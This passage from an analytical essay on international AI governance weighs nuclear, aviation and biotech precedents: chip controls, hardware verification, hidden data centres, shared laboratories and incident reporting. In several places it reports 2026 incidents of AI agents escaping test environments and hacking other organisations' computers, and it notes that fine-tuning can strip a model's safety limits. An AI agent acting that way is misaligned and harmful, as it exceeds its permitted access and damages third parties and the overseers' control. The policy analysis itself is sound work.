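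His case is strongest for the accidents of 2026, because the companies were easy to identify and the damage occurred in countries that already have laws against breaking into computers. But those laws usually punish people who intend to break in, and a developer whose test went wrong had no such intent. The fines are also smaller than he would like. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so it could fine a company a billion euros only if the company's sales were above about 33 billion. Punishment makes a developer more careful, but the developer still has to learn how to control a system that its own engineers don't understand. European and American courts also have little power over a Chinese laboratory.

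Others think slowing down is the greater danger. Trump has called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join other executives in asking for a slowdown, and said each company had to make sure its own technology was safe. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, also favoured continued rapid investment.

Their arguments are stronger than the word "hoax" suggests. If AI speeds up the search for medicines, more people die with every year of delay. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, yet he also wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries. Kratsios's point about elected representatives is also serious, because voters can remove a legislator who regulates AI badly but not an international official.

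That argument works less well across borders. Australians have no vote on the rules under which OpenAI tests its agents in the United States. The argument from the race with China has a similar weakness. It gives the United States a good reason not to stop alone, but also a reason to seek limits that both countries could verify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and neither government has done anything since September that contradicts him.

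Mottley wants the countries that buy AI to have control over it. Someone at the summit asked her whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have a switch to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and that the right to end the service "has to be a condition of the sale".

Such a switch would protect a country against a product that fails after its ministries and hospitals have come to depend on it. Those institutions would also need a temporary substitute, or switching the product off could do as much harm as the fault. The switch would not stop an agent that broke into a Barbadian bank from a computer abroad, because no contract would cover that agent. It also would not work on a model that people had already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. Mottley's other demand, that the developer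 should pay, is more useful in these cases, but Barbados would need help from the developer's home country to collect.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could decline to sell there on the country's terms. Refusing would be harder if the Caribbean, Africa and the European Union all asked for the same clause.

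## Which lessons from nuclear, biological and aviation rules carry over to AI?

Mottley's condition of sale has a precedent in aviation, where a country can refuse to admit an airline it considers unsafe. The refusal works because aircraft have to land at airports that governments control. A similar rule would suit AI models sold as a service over the internet, because a government can block the company that sells access. It would not suit downloadable models, because anyone can carry a copy across a border on a memory stick.

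An analogy between two technologies is sound if the feature that made the old rule work is also present in the new case. Other resemblances count for little. Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because it is scarce, difficult to make and easy to detect. Plutonium and AI may both be dangerous, but that doesn't show that inspectors could keep similar accounts of AI.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

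In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works, spanning four problem areas, that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

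- *The early years of a technology.* Some authors study the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Toby Ord argues that secrets leaked from the Manhattan Project so fast that no AI developer should count on a long lead and leave safety research until the end.
- *Strategy between rivals.* Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, no power dares to seize dominance through AI because the others could sabotage its data centres.
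- *International institutions.* The IAEA is the most common model here, and most of the authors who discuss it also stress its limits.
- *Safety regulation at home.* Some authors borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations. A developer would have to show in advance that its risks were below a set limit, and might have to insure itself against a large accident.

The papers largely agree on how AI differs from the other technologies. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes faster, and no event like Hiroshima has convinced everyone of the danger. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, warnings such as Baruch's failure, and examples of bold plans that serious people once considered.

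This justifies studying nuclear history, but it is a weak reason to copy a nuclear institution. The 43 works also provide less evidence than a reader might expect from so many, because many of them discuss the same few episodes, and someone who thought nuclear history irrelevant to AI would seldom have written a paper that met Hatz's criteria.

### Comparing the technologies

| | Can inspectors count it? | Who holds it? | How visible is harm? | Do rivals gain from each other's safety? | How fast does it change? |
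|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fissile material** | Yes, by weight | States and regulated companies | An explosion is unmistakable, a secret programme is not | Yes for accidents, less for weapons | Slowly |
| **Aircraft** | Yes, each is registered | Airlines and armed forces | A crash is usually public within hours | Yes, each carries the other's citizens | Slowly, and designs fly for decades |
| **Pathogens** | Hardly, because they multiply | Laboratories, hospitals and nature | Delayed, and easy to mistake for a natural outbreak | Yes, disease crosses borders | Methods change quickly |
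| **AI chips** | Yes when new, less easily after sale | Mostly a few large companies | Depends on what they run | Partly | A new generation every year or two |
| **Model files** | No, copying is almost free | Developers, and anyone who downloads one | May go unnoticed for days | Partly, but a safer model may also be a stronger one | Within months |

AI chips are most like fissile material, while model files are more like pathogens. Nuclear rules therefore fit the training of a model better than its later spread.

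Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes large resources to build and depends on physical things that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he takes the rules for genetic engineering as a model. An AI capability could move from the first group to the second within a few years as it gets cheaper to build.

### An IAEA for AI

The literature review *International AI Institutions* found 49 proposals for new AI bodies by 2023, and a large share of them referred to some kind of "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives one of the fuller designs. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries followed them, and help countries use the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose AI regulation the agency had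 certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield takes the agency's double mandate of control and service almost word for word from the IAEA's Statute.

Other designs are almost entirely about control. The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues describe would set standards and perhaps monitor whether states follow them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing services such as ChatGPT.

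All of these rely on chips in the way that nuclear safeguards rely on uranium and plutonium. Chips are better suited to this in one respect, because so few companies can make them. Belfield reports that each item on the main nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and it depends on machines that only ASML can build. A few governments could therefore track nearly every new chip from the factory, or halt production.

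The most advanced training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest runs might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

#### Efficiency gains

The main weakness of the parallel is that the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model keeps shrinking. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and that the number of chips falls at the same rate. After *t* years the model would take

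100,000 / 10^(*t*/2)

chips, which is 10,000 after two years and 1,000 after four. Bomb designers can economise on plutonium too, but physics limits how far they can go, and the IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kg for decades.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements and ask when each kind of check would stop working as the required number of chips falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips that were advanced in 2023, but may miss smaller ones. In the paper's example, a secret site could fall below that limit after two years.

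Al Ramiah and colleagues would deal with this by having experts lower the legal limit whenever a model achieved the same performance with less computation. That keeps the rule up to date, but each cut brings more owners under inspection. A limit that once applied to five companies could eventually apply to thousands of universities and small firms.

Chip controls would remain a good way to govern the most capable models, because a developer that wants to stay ahead will probably use as many chips as it can get. But chip controls are unlikely to keep any particular ability out of reach for long, so an agreement based on them might be useful mainly for gaining time. Wasil (2024) takes this view in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, and says such agreements should give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI rather than delay its development permanently.

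#### Copied models

Anyone who steals or downloads a trained model can use it without the chips needed to train it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that a user can cheaply remove a model's safety limits by training it a little further on dangerous material. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, prominent advocates of governing AI through chips, concede that nuclear technology has no exact equivalent to the release of a trained model.

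An inspectorate for chips would therefore also need rules on how developers guard their model files. It could do nothing about files already in circulation. A model that has been made public is more like a microbe that has escaped from a laboratory, except that no immune system or change of season will reduce the number of copies.

#### Secret sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and monitoring how known ones are used. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The proposals they compare concentrate on chips that inspectors already know about, somewhat as IAEA inspections in Iraq before 1991 concentrated on declared sites. Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns for a treaty, so its doubts about enforcing one are more persuasive than an opponent's would be.

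The research group Epoch AI identified the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but its survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If the number is 500,000, they could fill 50 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each, though most are probably doing ordinary work for small companies.

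If a treaty tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the treaty. Hidden chips would also wear out after some years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands. But a hidden stock might become more dangerous even as it shrank, if AI methods improved. A government could also import chips as a member in good standing and then leave the treaty, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible checks, finds no easy way to protect shared export controls against this.

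#### Checking what a chip is doing

The IAEA keeps more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. A seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, but it can't show what a chip is being used for, which an engineer can change in seconds. The 2025 draft treaty would therefore require continuous checks at declared sites, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

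Permanent inspection has a precedent in the START I arms treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, the treaty let American and Russian inspectors stay around the clock at certain sites in each other's countries and search every vehicle large enough to carry a forbidden item. Vehicle searches suit missiles, which have to leave a factory through the gate, but they would miss a trained model, which can be sent out over a cable.

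The alternative is to build the check into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such methods by how close they are to working. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long, and software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has properly tested that software against a customer who is trying to fool it. The methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, are among the least developed.

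Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. By then, five and a half to eight years from the start, the model in the earlier example would take only about 180 chips to train, or as few as ten. Costs may not keep falling at the estimated rate for that long, but governments that want this option would have to start funding the research well before they agree on a treaty.

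Ansari finds one nuclear lesson that carries over well. Like IAEA seals, the meters wouldn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left evidence.

#### Objections and replies

Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against the nuclear model in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a London think tank. They noted that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of nuclear material by its signature, while AI is essentially software and hard or impossible to contain. They also saw no hard evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, called verification practically impossible in an October 2026 interview with Lenta.ru.

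Belfield replies that although a finished model may be intangible, training one requires expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. His reply works well for the largest models but poorly for copies and small sites. The accidents of 2026 have somewhat strengthened his case on the evidence of danger. They showed that agents can escape from tests and break into other organisations' computers, though not that AI could kill millions of people.

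AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something everyone needs. Smugglers have already brought many advanced American chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make chips just as good. This limited control over supply is probably the strongest objection to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Excluding China gives it a reason to build its own supply, and it would need some benefit in return for joining.

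The article also argues that a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, so there is no obvious threshold to enforce. Klyman and Piliero draw a similar contrast because they think enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium have no peaceful purpose. But Japan built its Rokkasho plant to extract plutonium for power stations, and uranium enrichment is also a matter of degree. Negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran set a limit of 3.67 per cent on a continuous scale. Governments could set a limit on computation too, although they would have to keep changing it.

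The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer model for AI than nuclear rules are, because its inspectors regularly visit private factories that make ordinary products. A member can also demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. In that time, a company could delete files but could hardly move a large data centre. But no member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared a demand in return.

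Enforcement would be harder than inspection. Wasil describes how the chemical weapons inspectorate found that Syria had broken the treaty, and how Russia then protected Syria in the Security Council. In AI, compliance by the United States and China matters most, and each can protect itself there with its own veto.

### Building advanced AI together

Some proposals would avoid much of the inspection problem by moving the most dangerous work to one shared site. The investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI safety institute, proposed an "island" where an international team would do all research on superintelligence in a highly secure laboratory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for the last stages of the work.

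CERN's members share its costs because its accelerators are too expensive for most countries to build alone. Frontier AI is also too expensive for most countries to build alone. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, and no member expects to gain a military or commercial advantage from them. An international AI laboratory without these features would be much closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Unlike CERN, it would need inspectors to check that nobody was doing the same research elsewhere.

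Belfield's version would belong to the United States, its allies and their companies. It would concentrate the largest training runs at well-guarded sites, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to one company or one country. It is meant to establish control and to serve its members by sharing access. Agreements with rivals would come only in the last phase. Every defender of the Baruch Plan whom Hatz quotes would find this sequence familiar, and the RAND researchers she cites warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

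Ho and colleagues suggest two less ambitious bodies. One of them, an AI Safety Project also modelled on CERN, would give researchers the chips and models they need to study how to prevent harm. It would contribute to control only indirectly, by producing the knowledge that control requires, and it might do little good if it drew the best people away from the companies whose systems need fixing.

Their Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI for countries that companies neglect, much as Gavi buys vaccines. But a vaccine protects a child even in a village without electricity or a school, while an AI model needs power, internet access and people who know how to use it. A general-purpose model that helps a hospital design a treatment might also help someone design a poison, a risk that a measles vaccine doesn't carry. The Collaborative could reduce that risk by keeping the model on its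 own computers and answering requests instead of handing out copies.

### An aviation-style body

AI Frontiers prefers ICAO and similar organisations as models because they help countries use a widely available technology safely. The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Robert Trager and colleagues. According to *International AI Institutions*, their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, so foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Certified countries would restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries and of any product containing that AI.

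Like ICAO, this body would aim mainly at service, meaning products that people can use safely. It would control how carefully developers work, but not how far or how fast they advance the technology. Belfield doesn't see a strict choice between certifying countries and inspecting companies, since an agency could start with certification and add some inspections.

Incident reporting is probably the aviation practice that carries over best to AI. Investigators can learn from a crash because they have the wreckage and the flight recorder, and their findings are useful because thousands of similar aircraft are still flying. AI developers can keep a full record of what an agent did, which may be more informative than a flight recorder. Millions of people may also use the same model, and a developer that hosts it can correct a fault for all of them at once.

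Everyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, but a developer may be the only one who knows that its AI agent has misbehaved, so reporting would have to be compulsory. Alejandro Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, suggests that developers decide beforehand which events count as incidents. A rule could require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment, even if it does no damage. As in aviation, companies would report more honestly if the investigators' findings could not be used to punish them.

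Lessons also go out of date sooner in AI than in aviation. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may fail differently. ICAO takes about two years to adopt a standard, and the cost of training a given model could fall tenfold in that time. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI body work with smaller groups of experts who can move faster. The body should probably also avoid deciding by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, and Russia has used its membership to block updates to the control lists.

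**Audits of national regulators** transfer less well. ICAO's audits are useful partly because nearly every country has airlines and many need help supervising them. Only a few countries have frontier AI developers, and they are the countries that least need outside advice and can most easily ignore it. ICAO's auditors gave the American system high marks before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which suggests that auditors who review a regulator's laws and organization can miss its dependence on the companies it supervises. AI regulators could easily become as dependent, since developers employ most of the people who understand the systems.

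Restricting **market access** can put pressure on countries, but it is weak against the ones that matter most. Restrictions worked on Thailand and Mexico because their airlines needed foreign passengers more than other countries needed their airlines. With AI, customers often need the supplier more than the supplier needs them. A country that refused American models might turn to Chinese ones, and the two powers could end up certifying themselves and their allies. A large market such as the European Union has a better chance of securing compliance, at least from companies that want to sell there.

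Aviation also has the advantage that governments want their rivals' aircraft to be safe. This is partly true of AI. Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission, because an unauthorised launch would have been a disaster for both. But Jeffrey Ding's historical research, which Hatz discusses, found that complex safety technology is much harder to share, since explaining it can reveal how the rest of the system works. A method for keeping an AI agent under control may also make the agent more useful to an army.

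### Can companies restrain themselves as biologists did?

The 1974 pause involved only a few laboratories, most of which depended on public grants. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they depend on customers and investors. A company that stops while its competitors continue may lose both.

Even a small group can find it hard to keep such an agreement. Suppose that five companies agree to pause, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is

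0.9⁵ = 0.59.

With ten companies, the chance that all of them keep to the pause falls to 0.35. The true chance is probably lower, because once one company resumes, the others have a reason to follow. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law, which the biologists did not have to consider.

Companies sometimes keep voluntary promises. *International AI Institutions* cites a study that counts the Asilomar guidelines and the DNA suppliers' screening agreement among the more successful examples of unenforced rules. The DNA companies compete for revenue, but screening costs them little compared with what they earn. AI developers could probably keep a similar promise not to help customers make biological weapons, since hardly any honest customer would pay for that help. A promise to stop making models more capable would be far harder to keep,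 because most of their customers and investors are paying for more capable models.

Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments restrict how capabilities are used when they can't restrict the capabilities themselves. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, kept American and Soviet ships from manoeuvring dangerously close to each other without limiting either navy. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and Klyman and Piliero propose a similar promise about using AI to manipulate public opinion. American officials later accused China of breaking the 2015 promise, which makes the comparison less encouraging than they suggest. It is also often harder to prove who is behind a campaign of false messages than to see that a ship is coming too close.

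They also want developers to assess the risks of a new model in a secure facility before releasing it, as laboratories do with dangerous viruses. This applies the most useful idea from Asilomar, matching precautions to the estimated risk. The nearest equivalent to the biologists' weakened bacteria might be a model that runs only on particular chips, so a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "model locking" among other hardware controls, but such controls still need development.

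Asilomar-style restraint is meant only to control accidents and doesn't address who should benefit from a technology. Its success in the 1970s also owed a good deal to the National Institutes of Health, which controlled many of the scientists' grants. Private AI developers don't need grants, but they do need chips, and Belfield would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepted oversight. That would give a regulator much the same leverage over AI developers that the Institutes had over biologists.
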